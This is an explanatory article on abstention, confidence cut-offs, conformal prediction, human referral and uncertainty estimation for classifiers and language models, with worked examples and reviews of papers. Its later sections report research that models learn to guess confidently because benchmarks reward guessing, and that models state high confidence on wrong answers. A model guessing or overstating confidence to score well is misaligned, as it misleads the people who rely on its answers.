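Chow assumed that the true probabilities were known. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), the rule does poorly when the estimates contain large errors. For example, the inflated scores in the first section ranged from 94% to 99%, but three of the six predictions were wrong. With *c* = 0.2, Chow's rule would accept all six, for a total loss of 3, whereas abstaining on all of them would give a loss of only 1.2. Yet every correct prediction had a higher score than every wrong one, so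 a cut-off of 96.5% would have accepted only the three correct predictions. When the probabilities are doubtful, it is therefore better to choose the cut-off by testing it on labelled cases.

### Coverage and error

Coverage is the share of cases on which the system gives an answer. Raising the cut-off lowers coverage and, if the score ranks predictions well, also lowers the error rate among the remaining answers. The following invented example uses 1,000 labelled cases that the model did not train on, with a penalty of 10 for each wrong answer and 1 for each abstention.

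| Cut-off | Coverage | Wrong answers | Error rate | 95% range for the true error rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100 | 10.0% | 8.2% to 12.0% | 1,000 |
| 0.70 | 85% | 40 | 4.7% | 3.4% to 6.4% | 550 |
| 0.90 | 60% | 6 | 1.0% | 0.4% to 2.2% | 460 |
| 0.97 | 25% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% to 1.5% | 750 |

The cut-off of 0.90 has the lowest cost. This agrees with Chow's rule, which at these costs abstains whenever the chance of error exceeds 10%. The model is wrong on 34 (13.6%) of the 250 cases with scores between 0.70 and 0.90, so answering them costs more than abstaining.

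People who can't put a number on the costs usually fix either the error rate or the coverage. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes both methods. The first sets the highest acceptable error rate and finds the cut-off that gives the most coverage within that limit. The second sets the coverage, for instance because a clinic has only enough staff to review 20% of its cases. The cut-off is then the score that 20% of the held-out cases fall below. A trust score or an epistemic uncertainty estimate can replace the confidence score in either method, but no cut-off will catch the unfamiliar inputs that the trust score fails to flag.

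*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real systems with one that ranks every right prediction above every wrong one. If a model is right 90% of the time, perfect ranking would let it answer 90% of cases without a mistake. The model in the table makes 40 mistakes at 85% coverage, so its accuracy on the cases it answers is 4.7 percentage points lower than it would be with perfect ranking.

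Part of that shortfall may be impossible to remove. If every prediction had the same 10% chance of being wrong for reasons the inputs don't reveal, the error rate would be 10% at any coverage, and abstaining would only reduce the number of answers. Besides this aleatoric part, Rabanser and Papernot list a model class that is too simple, poor ranking, too few labelled cases, imperfect training and changes in the data. They caution that these sources interact, so it is better to use the list as a checklist than to add up the parts.

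They also tested ways to reduce the shortfall, using three networks on the CIFAR-100 photographs. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before the softmax, improved calibration but left the shortfall largely unchanged. With more than two classes, it can reorder predictions, but too slightly to matter much. Ensembles of five networks reduced the shortfall most. Corrections that sort scores into a few bins can do harm, because all the predictions in a bin get the same score, so the choice among them becomes random.

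### How few errors there may be

The error rate at a strict cut-off is estimated from very few mistakes. In the table, the 1.0% comes from six wrong answers, and the true rate could easily be twice as high. The cut-off of 0.97 produced no errors in 250 answers, but the true rate could still be above 1%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 answers without a mistake. The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases.

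Trying many cut-offs and keeping the best one makes the problem worse, because its low error rate may be due to luck. A simple remedy is to choose the cut-off on half of the labelled cases and measure its error rate on the other half. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) offers an algorithm that needs no such check. The user supplies a trained classifier, a score, labelled cases, a target error rate and a confidence level. The algorithm searches for a suitable cut-off and returns it with an upper bound on the error rate that holds with the chosen confidence.

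Using one cut-off for all cases also assumes that a given score means the same thing in every case. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes systems with several cut-offs, for example one for each class, which can help when the model is more accurate on some classes or when some mistakes are more serious. But each extra cut-off needs its own labelled mistakes. If the six errors in the table came from three classes, there would be only about two per class.

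### When to refer a case

So far, abstaining has had a fixed cost, as if nothing could go wrong afterwards. When a person takes over, that person can be wrong too. Suppose an error costs 10 whoever makes it, and a referral costs 1 for the reviewer's time. Referring is then worthwhile if

10 × (model's chance of error) > 1 + 10 × (reviewer's chance of error)

In other words, the reviewer's chance of error has to be more than 10 percentage points below the model's.

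Suppose a model sorts manufactured parts into good and faulty, and has a 40% chance of being wrong about each of two parts. One has a design the model has never seen, but an experienced inspector gets such parts wrong only 5% of the time. The other has a mark that could be dust or an impurity, and an inspector looking at the same picture does no better than the model.

| Case | Model's chance of error | Reviewer's chance of error | Cost of using the model's answer | Cost of referring | Cheaper option |
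|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar design | 40% | 5% | 4.0 | 1.5 | Refer |
| Ambiguous mark, same picture | 40% | 40% | 4.0 | 5.0 | Use the model's answer |
| Ambiguous mark, part in hand | 40% | 5% | 4.0 | 1.5 | Refer |
| Clear, familiar part | 3% | 2% | 0.3 | 1.2 | Use the model's answer |

The unfamiliar design and the ambiguous mark have the same total uncertainty, 0.97 bits, but only the design is worth referring to the inspector. A system that refers cases by total uncertainty would send both and waste the inspector's time on the mark. High epistemic uncertainty is a reason to refer, because a person may know what the model has not learned.

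The third row limits this rule, because an inspector who can turn the part, as in Henning's example, may resolve the ambiguity. Asking a reviewer is useful when the reviewer has knowledge or evidence that the model lacks. A case that is unfamiliar to the model can be just as unfamiliar to the reviewer, for example when a disease is new to both.

Using the model's answer on the ambiguous part is the better of two poor options. If the factory could scrap the part at a cost of 3, that would be cheaper than either. When there are more doubtful cases than reviewers can handle, they should get the cases where the model's chance of error exceeds their own by the most. These are not necessarily the cases where the model is most likely to be wrong.

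The rule needs an estimate of the reviewer's error rate, which few organisations have. They can get one by testing reviewers on past cases with known outcomes, some with high estimated epistemic uncertainty and some with high estimated aleatoric uncertainty. Measuring the error rate separately for each group of cases also shows whether the two uncertainty estimates are good enough to guide referrals.

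### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which outputs a set of classes, offers another way to choose a cut-off. The usual version works like this:

1. Choose how often the set should contain the right class, such as 80% of the time.
2. Take *n* labelled cases that the model did not train on. For each one, subtract from 1 the probability that the model gave to the right class.
3. Sort the results from smallest to largest and take the one at position 0.8 × (*n* + 1), rounded up. Call it *q*.
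4. For a new case, include every class with a probability of at least 1 − *q*.

Suppose that in nine labelled cases, the model's probabilities for the correct class were 95%, 92%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 45% and 20%. The results of step 2 range from 0.05 to 0.80, and the eighth smallest is 0.55, so the set for a new case includes every class with a probability of at least 45%. If the model gives two classes 80% and 20%, the set contains only the first, and the system can answer. With 52% and 48%, both classes are in the set, so the system abstains.

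If the new case comes from the same source as the nine labelled ones, its result is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the order. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the first eight, in which case the set contains the right class. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, though a poor model produces larger sets.

Papers on conformal prediction also use "coverage" for how often the set contains the right class. This can be confusing, because a system's sets can usually contain the right class even if it hardly ever gives a definite answer. "Hit rate" is a clearer term for this.

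The hit rate is an average over easy and hard cases, so it doesn't give the chance of a miss in any single case. It is also an average over possible calibration sets (the labelled cases in step 2). With a target of 95% and 100 labelled cases, about one calibration set in 20 leads to a true hit rate below 91%. With 1,000 labelled cases, that 91% rises to about 94%.

The guarantee also doesn't apply to definite answers alone. Suppose there are two classes and 100 patients, and five sets miss the right class. Sets that contain both classes can't miss, so if no set is empty, all five mistakes are among the definite answers. If the system abstains on 50 patients, 10% of its definite answers are wrong, although the hit rate across all 100 patients is still 95%.

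### Systems with more than one veto

Conformal prediction's guarantee fails when new cases come from a different source, so it makes sense to check for unfamiliar inputs first. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish novelty rejection, which withholds a prediction because the input is unlike the training data, from ambiguity rejection, which withholds it because the model can't separate the classes near that input. This can happen because the type of model is too simple or because the classes overlap, so ambiguity rejection doesn't always indicate aleatoric uncertainty.

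The simplest way to combine the checks is to withhold the answer if a case fails either one, but this also combines their false alarms. If 10% of ordinary cases fail one check and 15% fail the other, coverage of these cases falls to between 75% and 85%, depending on how far the two groups overlap. The system should also record which checks a case failed, since an unfamiliar case and an ambiguous one may need different treatment. A case can fail both, so stopping at the first failure can hide the second.

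*Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, June 2026) describes TRUECAM, a system that combines checks in this way. TRUECAM uses microscope slides to distinguish two common types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. Each slide is so large that the software cuts it into hundreds or thousands of tiles.

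TRUECAM's neural network has the same kind of last layer as SNGP-Het, which did well in the tests with known answers. TRUECAM discards tiles that look alike in both cancers, such as normal or inflamed tissue. An unfamiliarity check can then reject the whole slide. If the slide passes, conformal prediction returns one or both cancer types, and returning both counts as an abstention.

The main tests used 941 patients from The Cancer Genome Atlas, an American collection. Zhang and colleagues split the patients at random 20 times, each time using 65% for training and 15% for validation. They divided the remaining 189 into 100 for calibration and 89 for testing, and redrew this last division 500 times.

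The original network, an image classifier called Inception-v3, misclassified about 14 of the 89 test patients on average. With a target hit rate of 95%, TRUECAM misclassified fewer than four and abstained on about 15. About half of the reduction in errors came from better predictions rather than from abstaining. The new last layer raised accuracy from 84.3% to 87.5%, and discarding tiles raised it to about 90%, which would leave roughly nine errors before any abstention.

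With a target of 99%, errors fell by 93.8%, but coverage also fell sharply. Judging from the paper's figures, the system gave a single correct answer for only about 37 of the 89 patients without tile removal, and removing tiles did not increase that number. The definite answers were wrong 1.9% of the time, or about one in 53, although the paper describes it as one in 100.

The cut-off for the 99% target is also based on very little data. With 100 calibration patients, *q* is the largest of the 100 results, so the cut-off depends entirely on the one patient to whose cancer type the model gave the lowest probability. The text of the paper makes clear that the probability is an average over patients, although one formula could be mistaken for a guarantee about each patient.

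### Slides that show no cancer

Zhang and colleagues tested the unfamiliarity check with 218 slides of normal tissue taken from near tumours. When they mixed these with an equal number of cancer slides and left the check off, the hit rate fell from the intended 95% to 47.7%. Normal tissue has neither type of cancer, so every answer about it is wrong, and the expected hit rate for the mixture is half of 95%, or 47.5%.

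When the check was set to catch 98% of the normal slides, the hit rate recovered to 93.1%, but the check also rejected 13.1% of the cancer slides. If these rejections are unrelated to the 15 abstentions in 89, adding the check would reduce coverage of cancer patients from about 83% to about 72%.

TRUECAM adjusts the conformal cut-off to make up the remaining shortfall in the hit rate, using calibration data that include some unfamiliar slides. The hit rate then stayed close to 95% for various mixtures of cancerous and normal tissue, and TRUECAM abstained more often when there was more normal tissue. The adjustment requires examples of the unfamiliar slides that will turn up later. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a cut-off chosen in testing may not work as well on unexpected kinds of slide.

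The better score for the unfamiliarity check can differ between models, so it is hard to choose one in advance. For Inception-v3, a score based on ordinary class probabilities had an AUC of 0.960 for separating normal slides from cancerous ones, compared with 0.910 for the network's uncertainty estimate. For CONCH, a large model pretrained on many kinds of pathology image, the probability-based score had an AUC of 0.854, compared with 0.993 for the uncertainty estimate. Someone setting up such a check should try both scores on slides they want it to reject.

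Larger models also made fewer errors to begin with and abstained less. One of them, TITAN, was wrong less than 5% of the time on a second collection of slides. Because it was more accurate than the 95% target required, conformal prediction left some sets empty. An empty set is another kind of abstention, and here it is a sign that the target was too low to be useful.

### When conditions change

A cut-off can fail even if nobody submits the wrong kind of slide, because a new scanner or a different mix of patients may change how often predictions with a given score are correct. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues tested this in the influential *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) and found that recalibration on the original data fell short once the data changed, while methods that average several models held up better.

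Rabanser and Papernot found the same weakness in abstention when they tested artificially corrupted photographs and tissue slides from a hospital not used in training. As the corruption got worse, accuracy at a given coverage fell further below what perfect ranking would allow, so the system no longer reliably kept the easy cases. Even when corruption leaves the ranking intact, as it did in Mucsányi and colleagues' ImageNet tests, a fixed cut-off can fail. If predictions that score 0.95 are 99% accurate on clear images but 90% accurate on blurred ones, a system that accepts that score will accept both.

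Choosing a new cut-off on labelled cases from the new setting can restore the guarantee. Zhang and colleagues did this with a second American collection, using 100 of its 416 patients for calibration and the rest for testing. The hit rates met their targets, although the network had trained only on the first collection. However, with a target of 99% and before tile removal, only about 66 of the 316 test patients received a single correct answer, so the recalibrated system still couldn't classify most of them.

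Someone also has to notice when conditions change. People answer the referred cases, but often nobody checks the accepted ones, so mistakes there can go unseen for a long time. A clinic that expects 2% of accepted answers to be wrong could have an expert check 100 of them each month. If the rate were still 2%, seven or more mistakes would occur by chance less than once in 200 months. A sudden change in the share of cases the system withholds is also a warning sign, and it is easier to monitor because it doesn't require labels.

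### Do people decide better when they see a score?

Many systems show people the model's answer and its confidence and leave the decision to them. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested this in two experiments in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020). Seeing the confidence score helped participants trust the model more when it was more reliable, but that alone did not make their final decisions more accurate. The researchers suggest that the benefit also depends on whether people have knowledge that can make up for the model's errors, which is the same condition that makes it worthwhile to refer a case to a person.

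Seeing the model's answer may also make a reviewer less accurate. In the referral example, the inspector got unfamiliar parts wrong 5% of the time. Suppose she sees the model's answer first and adopts it in half of the cases, regardless of whether it is right. Her error rate rises to 22.5%, halfway between her own 5% and the model's 40%. Referring then costs 3.25 instead of 1.5, so most of the saving disappears. An organisation should therefore measure reviewers' error rates under working conditions, including whether they see the model's answer.

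Nobody has measured this for TRUECAM. Zhang and colleagues did not test it with pathologists handling the withheld cases, and they call for studies of how pathologists would use or override its answers and how that would affect patients. Their results show only that TRUECAM makes fewer mistakes by itself.

### Judging the model's explanations

Reviewers may also want to know why a model made its prediction. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty to decide whether to give an explanation and which of two types to give. A feature-importance explanation shows how much each input contributed to the prediction. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result. An example might be that the bank would have approved an applicant's loan if her income had been 10% higher.

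If epistemic uncertainty is high, their procedure gives neither a counterfactual nor feature importance, and reports that the model lacks relevant training. The reasoning is that an explanation describes the model, so where the model has learned little, the explanation reveals little about the world. If epistemic uncertainty is low and aleatoric uncertainty is high, the procedure gives a counterfactual, because a small change could plausibly alter the result. If both are low, it gives feature importance.

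Zhu and colleagues tested this on ten small tabular datasets with three ways of estimating uncertainty. They used the nearest training example whose label differed from the prediction as the counterfactual. Higher aleatoric estimates usually went with closer counterfactuals. The rank correlations between estimate and distance ranged from −0.45 to −0.89 for an estimator based on neighbouring examples, but from −0.69 to +0.30 for a random forest.

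The strong results for the neighbour-based estimator follow partly from how it is defined. It gives a high aleatoric estimate when nearby examples have different labels, so an example with a different label must be close. Apart from the filtering, the distance to that example is also the numerator of the trust score, so someone who has already computed a trust score knows roughly how far away the counterfactual is.

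For feature importance, they measured how much the explanation changed when they altered the input slightly. The explanation was usually less stable where aleatoric uncertainty was high, but not always. On a wine dataset, the neighbour-based estimator gave a correlation of −0.31, the opposite of what they expected. The correlation rose to +0.52 after they removed the 30% of cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty. This fits their argument that the aleatoric estimate is only worth consulting once the epistemic estimate is low.

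The evidence for withholding explanations is weaker. It comes mainly from the single most uncertain case in each of two datasets, such as an odd image in a collection of handwritten digits, for which the counterfactual made no sense. The experiments also measured only stability and distance. A stable explanation can still be useless to the person reading it, and usefulness would have to be tested with people who have decisions to make.

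## Judging the answers of language models

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most of the earlier methods don't work on its answers without changes. A trust score needs a fixed list of classes and labelled examples to measure distances from, but a language model's answer is free text and its developer rarely releases the training data. A deep ensemble needs five to ten separately trained models, which is too expensive when training even one costs so much. Even checking whether two answers agree is difficult, because "Paris" and "France's capital, Paris" are different strings with the same meaning.

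People therefore use the model's token probabilities, ask it how confident it is, or ask the same question several times and compare the answers.

### Token probabilities

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, which looks like a confidence score.

Multiplying the token probabilities together penalises long answers. If each token has a probability of 90%, a ten-token answer has a probability of about 35%. The usual correction averages the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them up. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) notes that this has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification.

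The probability a model gives a sentence also depends on how many ways there are to phrase the answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 80%, spread evenly over eight wordings, and a wrong answer 20%, all on one wording. Each wording of the right answer then has a probability of 10%, so the most probable wording is that of the wrong answer.

Some companies don't reveal token probabilities. One workaround is to run the answer through a second, openly available model and use its probabilities. But *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this measures the second model's uncertainty about the text. If the second model never learned the relevant fact, a correct answer can look doubtful.

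### Asking for a confidence figure

Any chatbot user can ask the model how sure it is. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), which tests this on brain scans, cites evidence that stated confidence can be better calibrated than token probabilities for models trained further on people's ratings of answers. It also cites audits in which stated confidence on wrong answers averaged between 82% and 97%.

Such averages show bad calibration, but they don't rule out good ranking. *Answer or Defer?* sets out to explain why stated confidence fails as a way of deciding which cases to pass to a doctor. It also describes a comparison of nine estimators on five medical image models, in which the estimators differed most at high confidence, where a clinician would act on the answer. An estimator's average performance can therefore be a poor guide to how it performs on the cases that nobody will check.

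In a less direct method, P(True), the model is shown several of its own answers and asked whether the main one is true. The confidence score is the probability the model gives to the token for "true", so this method also needs token probabilities.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues' method avoids the wording problem by comparing meanings:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with enough randomness in its choice of tokens for the answers to differ.
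2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second language model can judge.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and calculate the entropy of the groups.

If token probabilities aren't available, the share of answers in each group can replace the summed probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that this simpler version worked about as well.

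Suppose we ask when a town's library opened, and the right answer is 1912. Ten sampled answers, no two worded alike, give 1912 six times, 1921 three times and 1908 once. Then

semantic entropy = −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.30 bits

Without grouping, the ten different sentences would have an entropy of log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, the same as if the model had given ten different years. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting false answers, divides semantic entropy by this maximum, which would give a score of 0.39 here.

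The table compares this result with three other invented cases.

| Question | Meanings of the ten answers | Semantic entropy (bits) | Are the answers right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the library open? | 1912 six times, 1921 three times, 1908 once | 1.30 | Six of ten |
| When did the bridge open? | Ten different years | 3.32 | One at most |
| When did the station open? | The same wrong year ten times | 0.00 | None |
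| Name a town on the river | Five towns on the river, twice each | 2.32 | All |

The first two rows show what the method is for. The third and fourth show its main problems, which we discuss later.

Grouping can also go wrong. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model gave the launch of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year but not vice versa, so the method put the two answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful. Whether the difference matters depends on what the user wanted to know.

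### The tests of 2024

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a similar wrong one.

They tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, web searches and school mathematics. They withheld the passages that normally come with some questions, because the models would otherwise have made too few mistakes to study. Semantic entropy computed from ten answers had an average AUC of 0.790 for telling wrong answers from right ones. P(True) scored 0.698, entropy without grouping scored 0.691, and a classifier trained on the model's internal values scored 0.687. The classifier did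 even worse on kinds of questions it had not been trained on.

These models are now old, so the ranking of methods may have changed. In 2024, P(True) already worked better with larger models, and Farquhar and colleagues thought it might become more competitive for very capable models.

The researchers also tried the method on longer text. GPT-4 wrote short biographies of 21 people, and the researchers extracted 150 factual claims from them. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Comparing the new answers with the original claim identified false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was true. P(True) did slightly better only after the researchers withheld the most doubtful fifth of the claims.

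Generating the repeated answers takes most of the computation, though grouping them adds to it. If ten answers all have different meanings, checking each against the existing groups takes 45 comparisons, or 90 judgements counting both directions. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) instead trains a simple linear model to estimate semantic entropy from the language model's internal values, which avoids repeated sampling for each new question. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) keeps the sampling but uses Bayesian statistics to reduce the computation required.

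However, an estimate based on few samples can miss uncertainty. Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Its true semantic entropy is 0.47 bits, but there is a 35% chance that ten samples will all agree and give an estimate of zero.

### The same false answer every time

In the third row of the table, the model gives the same wrong year ten times, so its semantic entropy is zero. More samples wouldn't help, because a model that has learned a common misconception can repeat it a thousand times.

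Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover errors a model learned from false training data, or systematic failures of reasoning. The same limit applies to any score that uses only the model's own distribution of answers. If the library had opened in 1921 instead of 1912, most of the same ten answers would be wrong, but their entropy wouldn't change, because it is calculated without the true date.

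*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) includes what it calls a blindness test of semantic entropy. Its version samples 25 answers, sorts them by whether they support a claim, contradict it or do neither, and computes the entropy over these three groups. The entropy is zero whether all 25 answers support the claim or all contradict it. The share of answers that support the claim would distinguish these cases, but it would still be 100% for a falsehood that the model always repeats.

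Catching such errors requires evidence from outside the model, such as a reference work or a person who knows the subject. An easier precaution is to check a sample of the answers that scored zero. If 12 of 200 are wrong, the chance of error on questions of this kind is about 6% even when the model's answers agree.

### A TrustScore for language models

*TrustScore* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) turns a language model's answer into a multiple-choice question and tests whether the model chooses that answer again. The method has little in common with Jiang and colleagues' ratio besides the name, and it doesn't measure distances.

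Each question has five options: the model's original answer, three altered versions of it, and "None of the above". The software makes the altered versions by replacing one word or name with something similar, preferably another entry of the same type from the database DBpedia. When the question was who built the first temple in Jerusalem, the original answer was King Solomon and one alternative was Alexander the Great. The software repeats the test with new alternatives up to ten times. The score is 1 if the model chooses its original answer every time, and 0 as soon as it chooses anything else.

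This test is strict because a model that would choose its original answer 95% of the time, independently on each attempt, passes all ten rounds only 60% of the time. Some alternatives may also be true. In one example from the paper, the correct option calls the Outfield an "English rock band" and another option calls it an "English Power pop band". Many people would accept either.

Zheng and colleagues tested the score on 1,000 factual questions that three models had answered, and had people mark the 3,000 answers right or wrong. They also combined the score with a fact check, in which software retrieved ten passages from Wikipedia and GPT-3.5 judged whether the passages supported the answer. The table gives each score's correlation with the human judgements.

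| Model | TrustScore alone | Fact check alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 | 0.313 | 0.593 | 0.613 |
| LLaMA | 0.133 | 0.533 | 0.539 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.353 | 0.449 | 0.484 |

A correlation of 0.353 means that the score accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in whether GPT-3.5's answers were right, though the paper calls the correlations strong. The fact check did much better by itself, and adding the consistency test improved it by at most 0.035. The consistency test is therefore mainly useful when there is nothing to check an answer against. Even then, two general-purpose text scores it was compared with had slightly negative correlations, so doing better than them shows little.

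The experiment also left out every question that a model failed to answer or answered with something like "I don't know", so it can't show how the score works with models that already decline some questions.

A model that has learned a falsehood can pass all ten rounds, a weakness this test shares with semantic entropy. The combined score handles this better because it gives priority to the fact check. A consistent answer scores 1 if the passages support it, 0.6 if they neither support nor contradict it, and 0.2 if they contradict it. An inconsistent answer that the passages support scores 0.8.

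### Several right answers, or ignorance

In the fourth row of the earlier table, the model names five different towns on the river, and all of them are right. The semantic entropy is 2.32 bits, higher than for the library question, where four answers in ten were wrong. A cut-off that flags the library question would also flag the river question.

Semantic entropy can't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty because all the samples come from one model. The formula for ensembles would count semantic entropy as entirely aleatoric, yet Farquhar and colleagues, who state that they don't distinguish between the two kinds, use it to find gaps in what a model has learned. A language model's ignorance can appear as spread among its own answers because, when the training text doesn't settle a question, the best prediction is to spread probability over the plausible answers. Young's networks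 all gave the lamp a probability of 50% for the same reason.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues (2024), in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty by asking the model the same question again with an earlier answer included in the prompt. Suppose a model is asked to name a town on a certain river and gives each of two towns half the time. If both towns are on the river and the model has learned this, seeing one of them in the prompt shouldn't make it more likely to give that town again. If the model is guessing, it may copy the answer it was shown.

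Mutual information can measure how much one answer influences the next. For example, two models might each split their first answer evenly between two options. If one model's second answer is still split evenly, whatever its first answer was, its mutual information is zero. If the other model repeats its first answer 90% of the time, its mutual information is 0.53 bits, which under this method is a sign of epistemic uncertainty. Semantic entropy alone would not show this difference, because it is one bit for both models' first answers.

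The method assumes that a model is easier to influence when it hasn't learned the answer. A model that tends to copy its prompt regardless would seem not to have learned even the things it has. A model that always gives the same wrong year would give it the second time too, so its mutual information would be zero. The method therefore solves the problem in the fourth row of the table but not the one in the third.

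*Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) estimates epistemic uncertainty for questions that come with a text to read. The answer can be uncertain because the text doesn't contain it or because the model has misread the text, and a better model would help only in the second case.

### Clarifying questions

Sometimes a model's answers vary because the question is ambiguous. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Georgia, and the model answers "Tbilisi" five times and "Atlanta" five times. The semantic entropy is one bit. If a follow-up question establishes that the user means the country rather than the American state, all ten answers may become "Tbilisi", which would reduce the entropy to zero.

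A method called input clarification ensembling turns this into a measurement. It generates several clarified versions of a question, has the model answer each of them, and splits the uncertainty as follows:

total entropy = average entropy after clarification + information that the clarification gives about the answer

For Georgia, the first term is zero and the second is one bit, so the chatbot should ask. If the model instead guessed between the two cities for both versions of the question, the first term would be one bit and the second zero. A clarifying question would then annoy the user without improving the answer, and looking the answer up would be better. Disagreement between versions of the question is a sign of ambiguity, unlike disagreement between an ensemble's members. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) cites this method and splits uncertainty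 to decide when an agent, a model that carries out tasks in several steps, should ask for clarification.

The uncertainty about Georgia could be called aleatoric, because the words in the user's message don't determine the answer, or epistemic, because one clarifying question can remove it. For tabular data, the reply to this puzzle was that adding an input creates a new setting. ICLR Blogposts points out that this reply is weaker for chatbots. A chatbot's input can be any string of text up to some length, so the user's clarification changes the input but not the set of possible inputs.

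Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, conclude that the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is too limited for conversations, where the usual definitions lose their meaning. They instead propose research on the uncertainty that arises when users leave out information or don't fully define the task at first, on how a model can reduce uncertainty by asking follow-up questions, and on how it can express uncertainty in words or speech. For example, describing the two possible readings of a question would be more useful than giving a figure of 50%.

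*Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, by Baan and colleagues, lists eleven sources of uncertainty in language tasks. The list includes both reducible and irreducible sources, but an ICLR Blogposts article argues that none of the eleven fits neatly into either category. The article suggests that practitioners may find such a list easier to act on than the two-way split. Other linguistic problems it mentions are sentences with several meanings, ambiguous references, and missing context.

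The criticism seems right about the labels, but the question behind them is still useful. In the Georgia example, the user has the missing information, so a chatbot has to ask. For the library, the information is in a local archive, so the chatbot has to search. For a coin that someone will toss tomorrow, the information doesn't exist yet, so the chatbot has to give a probability. It can't choose between these responses from total uncertainty alone.

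Most of this research still concerns single questions. In *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) argue that it must move on to agents, whose uncertainty changes as they interact with users and tools. Small error rates can add up over a long task. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 98% of the time completes the whole task only 67% of the time, if mistakes are independent and never corrected. Oh and colleagues also name the lack of detailed benchmarks as an obstacle, so there is little evidence yet about which estimators work for agents.

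### Why a model guesses

A language model can produce a wrong answer confidently even when its token probabilities show doubt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame this on the way developers train and test models. ("Hallucination" is the common name for a plausible but false statement.)

Their argument has two parts. The first concerns initial training, in which a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. They relate producing true statements to the simpler task of sorting statements into true and false. If a model can't learn from its training data which statements are false, it will produce some false ones.

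The second part explains why later training doesn't remove the problem. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions reliably and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses, it scores 70 on average, with 30 wrong answers, but if it declines those questions, it scores 60 with no wrong answers. Developers who want a high place on a leaderboard therefore have a reason to train models that guess.

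If each wrong answer lost one point, the order would reverse, with guessing scoring 40 points and declining scoring 60. More generally, by Chow's rule, if a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above *t*. This threshold is 50% for a one-point penalty and 90% for a nine-point penalty.

Kalai and colleagues think developers should change the scoring of the leading benchmarks in this way, to stop penalising uncertain answers. They argue that extra tests for hallucination won't be enough as long as the main leaderboards reward guessing.

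This may not be the whole solution. A penalty encourages a model to decline questions when its confidence is low, but not when it has learned a false answer with certainty. The right penalty also varies between uses. And the claim that only changes to existing benchmarks can solve the problem may be too strong. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, Meta nearly halved the hallucination rate of Muse Spark 1.1, because the model declined more often, while xAI's Grok 4.5 hallucinates more than its predecessor. Both developers face much the same leaderboards, so a developer's own choices must matter too.

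The theory is also limited in scope. Kalai and Vempala's earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), put a lower bound on how often a calibrated model produces falsehoods, even under ideal conditions. *Innovation* (2026) explains that this framework covers text produced without a prompt. The framework also counts as a hallucination anything absent from the source of the training text. For a model trained on Wikipedia, that would include true statements that Wikipedia lacks. The bound therefore doesn't imply that a chatbot has to answer a user's question falsely, since it can decline to answer.

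### Radiology's Last Exam

The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India developed RadLE 2.0 (Radiology's Last Exam), a test from July 2026 that penalises confident mistakes. For each of its 200 cases, a model must give a diagnosis and rate its confidence from 0 to 4. "I don't know" is allowed as an answer.

The first version, from September 2025, measured only accuracy on 50 difficult scans. Radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45% and the best model 30%. Two months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, reported 51% for Google's new model, and an average of 57% over three further runs. The difference between 51% and the trainees' 45% is three scans out of 50, so the 51% alone is weak evidence that the model was better.

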